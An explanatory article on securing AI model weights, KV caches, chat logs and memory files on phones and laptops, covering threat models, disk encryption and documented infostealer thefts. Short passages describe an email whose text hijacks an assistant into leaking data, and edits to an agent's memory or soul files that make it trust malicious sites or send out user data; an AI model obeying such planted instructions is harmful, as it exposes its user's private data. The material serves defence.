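# Protecting model weights and conversations stored on edge AI devices

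## What does an edge AI device store, and who might take it?

An edge AI device is a phone, laptop, pair of smart glasses or other machine that runs an AI model on its own chips. Because it doesn't send each request to a company's servers, as an ordinary chatbot does, it responds with less delay, works without a network and keeps the user's text off other people's computers. Such devices are now common. Gemini Nano, Google's model for Android, was available on more than 140 million devices by April 2026, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). Apple announced two new on-device models in June, the larger with 20 billion parameters.

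Running the model locally puts two things worth stealing on the device: the model's weights and the conversation context. The weights are the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has them and the architecture (the plan of how the model's layers fit together) can run or alter the model. The conversation context is everything the assistant holds about its user, including chat logs, memory files, indexes of personal data and the model's working state. *FlexServe* (2026), a design for running language models securely on phones, explains that the weights are a target because training them took a great deal of data and computing, and the context is a target because apps feed the model chat history and the contents of the screen.

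### One question through a local assistant

An assistant that runs on a phone must load its model into working memory before it can answer a question. In *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues examined ten Android apps that run language models locally. All ten use llama.cpp, an open-source engine that loads the model from a file in storage. The file contains the weights and a description of the architecture, such as the number of layers and vocabulary size, so a thief who copies it needs little else to run the model.

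The size of the file depends on how many weights the model has and how many bits each one takes. For 8 billion weights:

- at 8 bits each, 8 billion × 8 ÷ 8 = 8 billion bytes, or 8 GB
- at 4 bits each, 8 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 billion bytes, or 4 GB

Both figures assume quantisation, which means rounding each weight to a coarser scale that needs fewer bits, at some cost in accuracy. Real files come out a little larger, because the format also stores scaling factors and may keep parts of the model at higher precision. The documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, at 14.96 GiB with 16 bits per weight. It comes to 7.95 GiB in an 8-bit format that really averages 8.5 bits, and to 4.58 GiB in a 4-bit format that averages 4.9. (A GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a GB.)

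The weights belong to whoever trained the model, though the developers of Llama and other open models have already made theirs public. Many commercial models are public models that a company has fine-tuned, or trained further, on private data. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) covers this case, in which the thief already has the public original and lacks only what the fine-tuning changed. Even when the weights are public, the user has an interest in keeping them from being altered. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on phone AI by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), describes how an attacker could extract the model from a traffic-sign app, plant a hidden trigger in it and put it back.

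While the assistant runs, its weights are in both storage and memory. llama.cpp loads the whole model, so the weights take up as much memory as storage. A device running Apple's 20-billion-parameter model keeps all of it in flash storage but loads only some weights into memory, depending on the prompt, with 1 to 4 billion parameters active at a time. A snapshot of memory would therefore miss part of the model that a copy of the flash would include. Storage can also hold more than one version of a model. 9to5Google's *Google explains why Android AICore occasionally takes up more storage* (2026) reports that after an update, Android keeps the old version of Gemini Nano beside the new one for up to three days in case the new one fails.

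Once the model is in place, a tokeniser turns the question into tokens, which are integers that each stand for a word or part of a word. Each token takes a few bytes and is held in a memory buffer. Tokens don't hide the text, since the model's tokeniser can turn them back into words. By this point the prompt probably contains more than the question, because the assistant has to search the user's messages and calendar to find out what the cardiologist wanted, then add the results to the prompt. Some of that added text came from other people, such as the cardiologist's receptionist. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) lists mail, photos, messages and the calendar among the data that Apple's new assistant needs.

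The model now processes the tokens, and its working state starts to grow. In each layer it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to find which ones are relevant, and combines the corresponding values. The keys and values of past tokens do not change, so the engine keeps them in memory and avoids computing them again for every new word. This store is the KV cache. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, gives its size per token in one layer as

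2 × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

where the 2 covers the key and the value, and the KV heads are the parallel sets of keys and values in a layer. Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 8 KV heads of dimension 128 and uses 2 bytes per number. That makes 4,096 bytes per layer and, over 36 layers, 144 KiB per token. A conversation of 32,768 tokens fills 4.5 GiB, about as much as the 4-bit weights of a model that size. Most conversations are far shorter. In one app, Xu and colleagues measured a cache that grew from 7.71 MB to 19.48 MB over a few turns.

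A KV cache doesn't look like text, but it belongs with the user's data because an attacker can recover the original text from it. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao et al., 2025) tests several ways to do this. The simplest reverses the multiplication that produced the keys. It works on the first layer of some older models but fails on most recent ones, whose keys have fewer dimensions than the input, so no unique inverse exists. In another attack, the attacker runs candidate tokens through a copy of the model, one position at a time, and keeps the candidate whose cache entry matches the stolen one. Trying the most likely next words first makes the search much faster. This attack requires the weights as well as the cache. The paper focuses on cloud servers, where the operator has both, but on a phone the two are usually in the same memory, so someone who can read one can probably read the other.

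The cache normally stays in memory, which phones are short of. *KVSwap* (Zhang, Xia and Wang, 2025) reports that Qwen3-4B needs 7.5 GiB for its 16-bit weights and another 9 GiB of cache to process four 16,000-token inputs at once. The KVSwap software writes the full cache to flash and keeps only a compressed version of the keys in memory, which it uses to predict which entries to fetch back. On a device that worked this way, the user's words would reach storage even if the app never saved a transcript.

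Once the model has produced an answer, the app turns the tokens back into text and usually writes the exchange to a chat log in its own storage area, though Iris, one of the apps that Xu and colleagues examined, keeps no log on disk. The log belongs to the user. At about four characters a token, the 32,768-token conversation takes up about 130 KB in English, roughly 1/35,000 the size of its cache. Over a 20-megabit connection, a thief could upload a hundred conversations of that length in about five seconds, while a 4.9 GB model would take more than half an hour.

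Last, the assistant may update what it keeps for later sessions. A memory file records facts in plain language, such as that the user has a heart condition. A search index holds embeddings, lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings near one another, so that a later question can find the right message. Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, count embeddings, summaries and inferred facts as private data in their own right, because they can reveal something that no single message mentions, such as the heart condition. A memory file takes up kilobytes, while an index grows with the user's archive. For 100,000 messages, each with one embedding of 768 four-byte numbers, the index would take about 300 MB. Both have to survive a restart, so the device keeps them in storage and loads what it needs into memory.

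### What can protect storage, and what can protect memory

Encryption at rest means encrypting data in storage. Phones and laptops routinely do this with a hierarchy of keys that typically depends on the hardware and the user's passcode. It does not protect data in use. A processor cannot run a language model on encrypted weights at a practical speed, so the device first decrypts them into memory. It does the same with a chat log when the user reads it.

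Protecting memory from the operating system requires hardware support. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor whose memory the ordinary operating system cannot read. The ordinary operating system and its apps make up the ordinary world, which papers call the rich execution environment (REE). TEE designs treat it as possibly hostile. Phones widely use Arm's TrustZone, which splits the processor, memory and devices into a secure and a non-secure side (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *TZ-LLM*). Fitting a language model into the secure side is awkward because an 8-bit Llama-3-8B, with its cache and scratch space, takes 8.4 GB, and phones have at most 24 GB for everything.

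Every protection also depends on a trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Engineers try to keep it small because any bug in it may undo the protection. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a design for running AI agents on edge devices, uses a newer Arm TEE that removes the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, from the trusted computing base. This takes out about 300,000 lines of code and leaves a monitor of about 27,000 lines to enforce the protection.

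Attackers also differ in how much of the model they can inspect. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a research review by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), uses the standard terms. White-box access means full knowledge of the model, including its weights and architecture, while black-box access means the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Anyone allowed to use the assistant has at least black-box access, and can use the answers to train a surrogate model, a copy that performs about as well as the original. Hiding the weights cannot prevent this. At best, it limits a thief to the black-box baseline, which is whatever an attacker can achieve without seeing the protected weights.

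### Six attackers

The attackers below are listed roughly from least access to most. A strict order isn't possible because a thief may have a locked phone but be unable to unlock it, while someone using malware can get into a phone without physically having it.

A malicious app on an Android phone cannot open an assistant's chat log without exploiting a bug in the system, because each app controls its own private directory and memory (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, *The Android Platform Security Model*, 2019). It can try weaker attacks, such as reading text off the screen. Weights may be easier to get, because Android treats anything a developer ships inside an app package as public. A model that the assistant downloads later into its private directory has the same protection as the chat log.

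Laptops usually isolate programs from one another less strictly. Malware running as the user can often read every file that the user can read. Infostealers, a type of malware that copies valuable files and credentials, usually have no more rights than the logged-in user. Encryption at rest does not stop them, because the system decrypts files for programs running under that login. Chung and Badhe include such malware in their list of attackers but treat keys in a protected store and other accounts' credentials as out of its reach.

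Someone who controls the operating system can also read the memory of any ordinary program. An attacker can gain this control by exploiting a bug in the kernel, the system's core, or by rooting the device, which means modifying the system so that some programs escape its sandboxing. *FlexServe* assumes such an attacker, who takes the weights and the user's data from memory while the model is running. The operating system's supplier could in principle do the same. Chung and Badhe note that a malicious provider could read local files, observe memory or ship a hostile update, but they set this case aside as equivalent to a compromised system.

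Encryption at rest is mainly meant to protect a locked device in the hands of someone such as a thief or a customs officer. Mayrhofer and colleagues rank a person holding the device as most constrained when it is powered off, less constrained when it is running but locked, and least constrained when it is unlocked. The unlocked case includes an abusive partner who shares the phone and can read the conversations by opening the assistant.

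A laboratory that has opened the device can attach probes to the memory chips or look for side channels, which leak information through timing, shared caches, power use or radio emissions. Designers often leave this attacker out of their threat models. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, as do Wang and colleagues, who explain that TrustZone does not encrypt memory.

The device's own owner can attack from any of these positions, and has the passcode and unlimited time. The owner can install any app, try to root the system and, with the right equipment, open the case. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* assumes an attacker of this kind, a device owner who fully controls the phone and records all the disguised weights that leave the TEE. This attacker also queries the model to collect training data for a surrogate, typically less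 than 1% of the amount the developer used.

Another adversary, unlike those listed, never gains access to the device. A stranger can send an email whose text the assistant treats as a command, causing it to hand over private data. More secure storage would not prevent this, and Sullivan points out that encryption cannot stop an assistant from misusing access it already has.

### Why the owner is both protected and suspected

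A user who talks to a local assistant wants to keep the conversation from thieves, malware and curious relatives. Protection that serves this aim is user-protecting. It can rely on the owner to cooperate by picking a passcode and installing updates, because the owner does not want the data to leak.

The developer, by contrast, needs security that works against the person holding the device. Huang and colleagues write that shipping a model to the user's device moves it outside the boundary that the developer controls. The developer does not know who will own the device and cannot watch what they do with it. Every copy of a given model also contains the same weights, so one owner among millions who extracts them can release them, whereas a thief who breaks into one phone gets one person's conversations.

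The same mechanism rarely protects both the weights and the conversations. A passcode keeps a thief out of the chat log but doesn't keep the owner away from the weights. Conversely, the system by Abdollahi and colleagues keeps the weights and the KV cache in protected memory, but the user's request still arrives through an app in the ordinary world, where a compromised operating system could read it as the user types. They chose this design because they assume that users trust their own devices, including the ordinary world, while the companies that supply the model and the agent do not. Researchers also want to protect the KV cache for different reasons, Luo and colleagues because it contains the user's words and Wang and colleagues because it might help someone steal the model.

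Research has focused more on protecting developers than users. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on defences for on-device models and found that about half address theft of intellectual property. Products and prototypes also differ in whom they protect, with Android's AISeal meant for the user's records and TZ-LLM for the developer's weights.

Android requires the user, the platform and the developer to all consent to an action. A chat log in an app's private directory is under the app's control, so the user normally cannot open the file directly, even though it contains their own messages. Mayrhofer and colleagues note that controlling a file in this way does not mean owning it.

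The table sets the attackers against the assets, for a device that encrypts its storage and runs the model in the ordinary world.

| Attacker | Weights | Stored conversations, memory files and indexes | KV cache and tokens in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious phone app | Open if they ship inside an app package | Closed, short of a system bug | Closed, short of a system bug |
| Malware running as the user, on a laptop | Usually open | Usually open | Depends on the operating system |
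| Someone who controls the operating system | Open | Open once the user has unlocked the device | Open |
| Someone holding a locked device | Closed, unless the lock or the encryption fails | Closed, unless the lock or the encryption fails | Closed, unless the lock fails on a running device |
| Laboratory with the opened hardware | Exposed in memory while the model is loaded | Closed without the keys | Exposed while the device is running |
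| The owner | Main suspect, with every route above available | Entitled to read them | Entitled to the words, but could use the cache to help copy the model |

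## How does storage encryption work, and when does it stop helping?

Phones and laptops encrypt their storage with AES, a standard cipher that uses a key of 128 or 256 bits. Trying every possible key is infeasible, so an attacker looks for where the device keeps the key. A key stored unencrypted beside the data would protect nothing, and few users could memorise 256 random bits. Devices therefore encrypt one key with another, a method called key wrapping, so that the second key controls access to everything the first one protects. Several wrappings in a row form a key hierarchy, which runs from the file to a secret that stays inside the device's hardware, usually combined with the user's passcode.

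### The chain on an iPhone

On an iPhone the hardware secret is in the Secure Enclave, a separate processor for cryptographic work. According to Draschbacher (2026), in *iOS Platform Security*, it generates a unique key, the UID, at the factory. Apple (2026) describes what happens when an app, such as a local assistant, saves a chat log:

1. The system creates a new 256-bit key for that file.
2. A hardware AES engine encrypts the file with this key on its way to flash storage.
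3. The Secure Enclave wraps the file key with a class key. Many files share a class, which determines when the system can read them.
4. The system stores the wrapped file key in the file's metadata and encrypts the metadata with a further key.
5. The Secure Enclave protects the class key with the UID and, in all but the weakest class, with the passcode as well.

Opening the log reverses these steps. The Secure Enclave unwraps the file key, then wraps it again under a temporary key that it set up with the AES engine at startup. The main processor, which runs the apps and the operating system, passes the rewrapped key to the AES engine but never has the unwrapped file key.

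Because the last step needs both the passcode and the UID, a thief can't copy the flash chip and guess passcodes on a faster computer. Each guess has to go through the phone's own Secure Enclave.

According to Apple's *Data Protection overview*, a Mac with Apple's own chips uses one key for the whole volume by default. The user's password helps protect that key only if the user turns on FileVault, the Mac's disk encryption setting.

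### Rewrapping and erasing an 8 GB model

Suppose a device encrypts an 8 GB model with a 256-bit (32-byte) key, and wraps that key with another derived from the passcode and the hardware secret. When the user changes the passcode, the device unwraps the model's key with the old wrapping key and rewraps it with the new one. It doesn't have to re-encrypt the model, which is 250 million times as large as the key. An iPhone doesn't rewrap the model's key either, because a new passcode only requires it to rewrap the class key.

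Erasing is just as quick. If the device destroys every copy of the 32-byte key, the 8 GB file stays in storage but nobody can read it. The iPhone's Erase All Content and Settings command works this way. It destroys a key that the device needs to read any file's metadata. Apple notes that this key adds no confidentiality and exists so that the device can erase it quickly.

The hard part is making sure that no copy of the key survives, because flash storage often writes new data to a fresh location and leaves the old data in place for a while. Where the phone's secure hardware supports rollback resistance, Android uses it to stop anyone from restoring a deleted key. Otherwise, Android stores 16,384 random bytes beside the key, and the key can't be recovered without all of them.

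Destroying a key also has no effect on copies that are encrypted with a different key or not encrypted at all. If a user backs up an iPhone to a computer without choosing an encrypted backup, the computer stores the files unencrypted, whatever their data protection class on the phone.

### Trying every passcode

Apple's *Passcodes and passwords* puts the time for one guess at about 80 milliseconds, because the device deliberately repeats a calculation many times. For a six-digit passcode:

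1,000,000 guesses × 0.08 seconds = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

A passcode of six random lowercase letters and digits has 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possibilities, so guessing it would take up to five and a half years. On average, the attacker would succeed in half that time.

So the slow calculation alone would protect a six-digit passcode for less than a day, but attempt limits add far more protection. The Secure Enclave imposes a wait of one minute after the fourth wrong guess, then 5 minutes, 15 minutes, 1 hour, 3 hours and, after the ninth, 8 hours. These waits add up to 12 hours and 21 minutes. After the tenth wrong guess, the phone erases itself if the user has turned on Erase Data. Otherwise, it stays locked until someone connects it to a Mac or PC. Restarting the phone during a wait starts that wait over.

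An attacker who gets ten guesses at a random six-digit passcode has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The chance is much higher if the passcode is a birthday. It also rises if the attacker can get around the limit on guesses, as forensic unlocking tools try to do.

An encrypted iPhone backup has no such counter. The computer runs the backup password through 10 million rounds of calculation, but the result doesn't depend on any particular device. Apple acknowledges that an attacker could spread the guessing across many computers, and recommends a strong password.

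### Android's two storage areas and its Keystore

All devices that launch with Android 10 or later must use file-based encryption, which gives each user two storage areas with separate keys. Device-encrypted storage becomes available once a trusted version of the operating system has started, so alarms can ring and calls can come in before anyone enters a PIN. Credential-encrypted storage stays locked until the user first unlocks the phone after it starts up. Apps use this storage by default, so an assistant's chat log normally goes there.

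Android places a random secret, called the synthetic password, between the PIN and the key to credential-encrypted storage. The synthetic password never changes. When the user picks a new PIN, the phone replaces only the protection around it, much as an iPhone rewraps its class key.

To check a PIN, the phone first runs it through a calculation that takes about 25 milliseconds. This usually adds little security, as Android points out, since a million guesses at that speed would take only seven hours. The phone then passes the result to a secure element, a separate tamper-resistant chip that holds another random secret needed to recover the synthetic password. The chip also limits the rate of guesses, and on phones without one, the TEE does this.

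Android's *Keys and Credentials*, part of the rules that phone makers must follow, requires a delay of at least 24 hours between guesses after 150 failed attempts. At that rate, trying the remaining six-digit PINs would take about 2,700 years.

Apps can add their own layer of encryption with Android Keystore, which holds cryptographic keys for them. The app sends data to a system process and receives the encrypted or decrypted result, so the key never enters the app's memory. On suitable hardware, the key stays inside the TEE or, on some phones, inside StrongBox, a more isolated component with its own processor, storage and random-number generator.

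StrongBox hardware is low-powered, so an assistant would be unlikely to use it to encrypt a large database directly. It could instead encrypt the database with an ordinary 32-byte key and have StrongBox wrap (encrypt) that key. The wrapping key would stay in the hardware, but the database key would be in the app's memory whenever the database was open.

Keeping a key inside hardware doesn't necessarily stop an attacker from using it. According to Android's documentation, someone who compromises the operating system may be able to use any app's Keystore keys on that device, though not copy them elsewhere. An app can reduce this risk by requiring a fingerprint or PIN each time it uses the key.

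### Windows and the TPM

Most Windows computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is either a separate chip or an isolated part of the main chipset. It holds a root key and uses it to encrypt, or wrap, other keys. It can also seal a key, so that the key unwraps only if the computer has started in the expected way. According to Microsoft's *How Windows uses the TPM*, each piece of startup software computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the next piece and sends the hash to the TPM before the next piece runs. If a thief starts the laptop from a USB stick, the hashes are different and the TPM will not unwrap the key.

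BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption system, encrypts data with a full volume encryption key. A volume master key encrypts that key, and the TPM protects the volume master key. The drive stores both keys in encrypted form.

In the default setup, a stolen laptop that starts normally unlocks its own drive without the user's password, and Microsoft notes that the key may already be in memory at the sign-in screen. From then on, the data is protected by the sign-in screen and the hardware around the memory, not by the encryption. Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures* calls this setup suitable against an unskilled thief, but recommends adding a startup PIN against someone with the skill and time to open the case, because getting past a TPM without a PIN can be affordable.

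If the device uses a PIN, the TPM limits guesses. According to Microsoft's *TPM fundamentals*, Windows sets the TPM to lock after 32 failed attempts and to forget one failure every ten minutes. After the first 32 guesses, an attacker gets about one every ten minutes, so trying all one million six-digit PINs would take about 19 years.

BitLocker also wraps the volume master key with a recovery key, in case the TPM fails or the user forgets the PIN. Anyone who has the recovery key can unlock the drive without the TPM. On home computers that encrypt themselves automatically, Windows uploads the recovery key to the owner's Microsoft account. Schneier (2026) points out in *Microsoft is Giving the FBI BitLocker Keys* that police can demand it from Microsoft with a warrant.

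If such a computer has only local accounts, Windows encrypts the drive but leaves an unencrypted key on the same drive. Microsoft's *BitLocker overview* describes the device as unprotected even though its data is encrypted.

### Altered files and old copies

Encryption hides a file's contents but doesn't necessarily reveal whether someone has changed them. iPhones, Android phones and BitLocker typically encrypt file contents with AES in a mode called XTS, whose output is exactly as long as its input. The encrypted data therefore fits in the same disk space, but there is no room for a check value that would detect changes. If an attacker alters part of an encrypted file, the device decrypts the altered block to garbage and raises no error.

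Authenticated encryption adds the missing check. AES-GCM, the most common kind, takes a key K and a nonce N, a number that must never repeat under the same key. It encrypts the nonce together with a block counter i to get a random-looking block, then combines that with block i of the text:

Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ E_K(N, i)

P is the original text, C is the encrypted text, E_K is AES under the key, and ⊕ flips the bits of P where the random-looking block has a 1. With this step alone, the data would be easy to tamper with, because flipping a bit of C flips the same bit of P. An attacker who knew the layout of an assistant's settings could turn a "no" into a "yes" without the key.

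Besides encrypting a file, AES-GCM computes a tag, normally 128 bits long, that lets the device detect changes to the file. It treats the encrypted blocks as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates the polynomial at a secret point derived from the key, and masks the result with another encrypted block. When the device opens the file, it computes the tag again and rejects the file if the two tags differ. Reusing a nonce with the same key exposes relations between the two plaintexts and can let an attacker forge tags. Android uses AES-GCM to encrypt its storage keys, where changing a single bit would matter a great deal.

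A correct authentication tag shows that a holder of the key produced the file at some point, but not that the file is the latest version. Suppose an attacker copies an assistant's encrypted memory database on Monday. On Wednesday the user tells the assistant to forget a diagnosis, and on Friday the attacker puts Monday's copy back. The key hasn't changed and the old nonce and tag still match the old data, so the database opens normally and the diagnosis returns. The same attack could restore a malicious instruction that the user had removed.

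To detect that an attacker has restored an old copy of the database, the device needs a record of the current version that the attacker can't roll back. One way is to use secure hardware to keep a counter that can only go up, and include its value in the data that the authentication tag covers. If the restored database contains the value 41 and the hardware counter is at 57, the app rejects the database.

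Device makers use replay protection for their most sensitive data. Apple stores an anti-replay value alongside the authentication tag for each block of the Secure Enclave's memory. The TPM keeps its own count of failed guesses, which an attacker can't reset by restoring old files to the disk. File encryption doesn't automatically give an assistant's database this protection, so its developer would have to add it.

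### Which keys are available when

How well these keys protect a user depends on the device's state. Forensic examiners distinguish between a phone before first unlock, which has restarted but not yet received its passcode, and one after first unlock, which someone has unlocked and then locked again. The table shows what the device can decrypt in each state. Its iPhone column uses the names from Apple's *Data Protection classes*, and its Windows column assumes BitLocker with no PIN.

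| State | iPhone | Android | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Restarted, not yet unlocked | Files in the No Protection class | Device-encrypted storage | The whole drive |
| Locked after use | The above, plus files in Protected Until First User Authentication. The phone can also write new files in Protected Unless Open | Both storage areas | The whole drive |
| Unlocked | Everything, including files in Complete Protection | Both storage areas, though some Keystore keys may need a fresh fingerprint or PIN | The whole drive |

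The iPhone discards the key for Complete Protection ten seconds after it locks, if the user has set it to require a passcode immediately. Windows has a comparable option, *Personal Data Encryption*, which encrypts individual files and, at its stricter level, discards their keys one minute after the screen locks. Microsoft offers it only in the Enterprise and Education editions. Recall, the Windows feature that keeps a searchable history of the screen, ties its keys to the TPM and to Windows Hello, the system's face, fingerprint or PIN sign-in.

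Closing a laptop's lid usually puts it to sleep, which keeps the memory powered and leaves the BitLocker key in it. Hibernation saves the memory's contents to the encrypted drive and locks the drive, but without a startup PIN, the computer unlocks the drive automatically when it wakes.

### What a background assistant gives up

An assistant that sorts notifications, indexes new messages overnight or answers spoken questions has to read its files while the phone is locked. If it kept its index in Apple's Complete Protection class, it would lose access seconds after the phone locked. It needs keys that stay usable from the first unlock until the phone restarts. On an iPhone, the Protected Until First User Authentication class provides this and is the default for third-party apps. On Android, credential-encrypted storage works the same way.

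Users are at risk if their phone is stolen or seized while locked, as most phones are most of the time. The lock screen still blocks the thief, but the phone already has the key to decrypt the assistant's files, so an attacker who breaks into the running operating system could read them without the passcode. If the phone had just restarted and not yet been unlocked, the same break-in would yield only encrypted files. Someone about to cross a border is therefore better off turning the phone off than locking it.

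A developer can reduce this drawback by giving up some features. Protected Unless Open uses a public key to encrypt new files and a private key to decrypt them. The public key stays available while the phone is locked, so an assistant could save incoming messages overnight, but it could not index them or answer questions about them until the next unlock. An assistant could also split its data, keeping the day's calendar available in the background and its notes on the user's health in Complete Protection.

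None of these choices keeps the weights from the owner, who knows the passcode. Developers sometimes encrypt the model with a key hidden inside the app, but the app needs that key to run the model, so the owner can search for it.

### Data in use

All of these designs are limited because a program must hold decrypted data to use it. Even if the Secure Enclave keeps the file key away from the main processor, an attacker who controls the operating system doesn't need the key once the decrypted chat log or model is in memory.

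BitLocker also exposes the key. Microsoft's older post *Protecting BitLocker from Cold Attacks (and other threats)* explains that disk encryption keys have to be in system memory for encryption to be fast enough for practical use.

Microsoft says BitLocker is meant to stop a thief who has the laptop but not the owner's credentials. It does nothing to stop an infostealer, which has the owner's login and doesn't need physical access.

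## How have stored conversations and assistant memories been stolen?

Before anyone had documented the theft of an assistant's files, researchers showed that other programs could easily read them, starting with an app that had been public for about a week.

### ChatGPT on the Mac

OpenAI released its ChatGPT app for Mac to all users in late June 2024. On 2 July, the engineer Pedro José Pereira Vieito revealed that the app was saving conversations as plain text, according to *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024). He wrote a small program, ChatGPTStealer, that displayed them in a window outside the app. *ChatGPT Mac App Stored User Chats in Plain Text* (MacRumors, 2024) reports that Jay Peters, a journalist at The Verge, tried the program successfully and could also read the chats without it by changing a file's name.

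macOS can confine an app to a sandbox, which keeps its files apart from those of other apps. The system asks for the user's permission before one app reads another's sandbox, as Neowin explains. Apple requires sandboxing in its Mac App Store, but OpenAI distributed the app only through its own website and had opted out. Any other program could therefore open the chat folder, and according to heise online's *ChatGPT app for macOS saved all chats unprotected and in plain text*, doing so triggered no permission request.

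The folder could also hold far more than the user had typed on that Mac. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Mac App Stored Conversation History Outside the Sandbox* reports that its writer found an entire ChatGPT history there after signing in, before using the app for any conversations.

OpenAI responded with an update that encrypts the chats. ChatGPTStealer stopped working, and Peters could no longer read the files. These checks show that the chats were no longer stored as plain text, but they did not test how well the app protected the encryption key. *Vulnerabilidad en OpenAI ChatGPT (CVE-2024-40594)* (2024), an entry in a database run by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the original flaw's severity as low, at 2.3 out of 10. The score is probably low because an attacker must already have a program running on the Mac, but an infostealer meets that condition.

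Today, the app keeps different data on the Mac depending on the kind of chat. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT desktop stores conversations on the user's computer by default, with cloud storage as an option. However, OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app* explains that regular chats stay in the user's online account, while the Mac may hold some data, such as chat titles.

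The difference may come from Work and Codex, two agents in the same app that can use local files. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that desktop Work threads stay on the user's computer (quoted in Willison, 2026). Another OpenAI help page adds that the cloud may hold messages and task context even when Work runs locally. Someone who copied the Mac's files might therefore get whole Work threads but only the titles of regular chats. Neither Sataua's article nor OpenAI's page on data retention mentions whether the app encrypts its local files.

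Sataua describes a plugin, released in August 2026, that lets ChatGPT search Apple Messages. The plugin reads messages only when a user's request requires them, but what it reads becomes part of the conversation. The stored conversation can then include texts from friends who never agreed to share them with an assistant.

### The OpenClaw theft

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's computer. It first appeared in November 2025 and was formerly named Clawdbot, then Moltbot. It keeps its settings and memories in text files, so both the user and the agent can easily edit them.

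On 26 January 2026, Hudson Rock, a security vendor that sells data about infostealer infections, warned in *ClawdBot* (2026) that the agent stored memories, user profiles and login tokens as plain text, often readable by any process running as the user. The report included a sample memory file containing a company's VPN password. The sample was a reconstruction, so it illustrates what such a file could contain but is not evidence of what any user's file did contain.

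By mid-February, Hudson Rock had found that an infostealer had copied a user's OpenClaw files. The table lists what it took.

| File | Contents | What it could allow |
|---|---|---|
| openclaw.json | The user's email address, the location of the agent's workspace, and a gateway token | Connecting to the agent from another computer if its network port is exposed, or posing as the user's client in requests to the gateway |
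| device.json | The device's public and private keys | Signing messages as the victim's device, which might get past checks for trusted devices and open encrypted logs or paired cloud services |
| soul.md | The agent's principles and behavioural limits | Learning how the agent behaves and how freely it handles the user's data |
| AGENTS.md, MEMORY.md and other memory files | The agent's working context and memories | Learning about the user's activities, messages and plans |

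The gateway token gives a thief the most direct way to reach the victim again. The gateway passes requests to the agent, and Hudson Rock had warned in January that a thief with the token could run commands on the computer. This works remotely only if the gateway accepts outside connections. The Hacker News cites an analysis by another security vendor, SecurityScorecard, that found hundreds of thousands of OpenClaw instances exposed to such connections.

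Hudson Rock describes what a thief could do with the files but does not report that anyone did it. The stolen soul.md included an instruction for the agent to be "bold with internal actions" such as reading and organising, and Hudson Rock infers that the memory files likely contained daily logs, private messages and calendar events.

Alon Gal, Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, told The Hacker News that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an infostealer sold to criminals since 2018. It used a general file-grabbing routine, which searches for file extensions and folder names that tend to indicate secrets. Hudson Rock gives *.openclaw* as an example of such a folder name, so the operator may have added it to the search list. Even so, the malware had no module for interpreting OpenClaw's files, and Hudson Rock thinks it collected the agent's whole context by accident while looking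 for ordinary credentials.

An attacker who could edit the files as well as copy them could do more lasting harm. Hudson Rock warned in January that an attacker could add false facts to MEMORY.md, or new instructions to SOUL.md, so that the agent later trusts a malicious website or sends out the user's data. A basic infostealer only copies files, but criminals sometimes install it with a program that gives them remote control.

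### Stealers that look for agents

Hudson Rock predicted in February 2026 that malware developers would soon target agents deliberately, and evidence of this appeared later that year in infostealers' collection rules. An operator typically sends each infected computer a list of files to copy, specified by folder, name and extension, sometimes with limits on file size. To target a new agent, the operator may only have to add its folder to the list. Computers that are already infected can then start sending the agent's files.

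In *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*, Rubín examined these rules for Gen Digital, an antivirus vendor. The infostealer Amatera looks for data from the coding agents Cline and Continue, and Remus looks for data from Claude, Cursor and OpenCode. On Macs, Djinn Stealer looks for data from six such tools. Rubín writes that agent data was appearing in another stealer's rules almost every day.

Gen Digital also gives several counts, which measure different things:

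- Over three months, its software detected Amatera or Remus on the Windows computers of tens of thousands of users. The counts for the two may overlap.
- Over 30 days, it saw more than 5,000 samples of CallbackBeaver, a stealer that has added Cursor and Claude to its targets. A sample is a copy or version of the malware, so this is not a count of victims.
- In the first half of 2026, it detected infostealers of any kind on the devices of more than 3.3 million users.

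The 3.3 million figure covers every infostealer, including those not known to target AI, so it shows the size of the whole infostealer trade, which now includes agent data. The first count comes closest to measuring how many people were at risk, but a detection often means that the antivirus software blocked the malware. None of the three figures shows how many people lost conversations.

Other vendors have found the same shift. Symantec studied Aoki, an infostealer whose earlier versions took data from browsers, password managers and cryptocurrency wallets. Coker (2026) reports in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* that the newest version also copies Claude's settings file, cookies from the Claude and ChatGPT apps, and login tokens for several coding assistants. About a week later, Boero (2026) reported in *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement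 à vos comptes et sessions Claude* that Check Point had identified Aokigahara, a stealer with similar targets. Given the similar names, both vendors may be describing the same malware.

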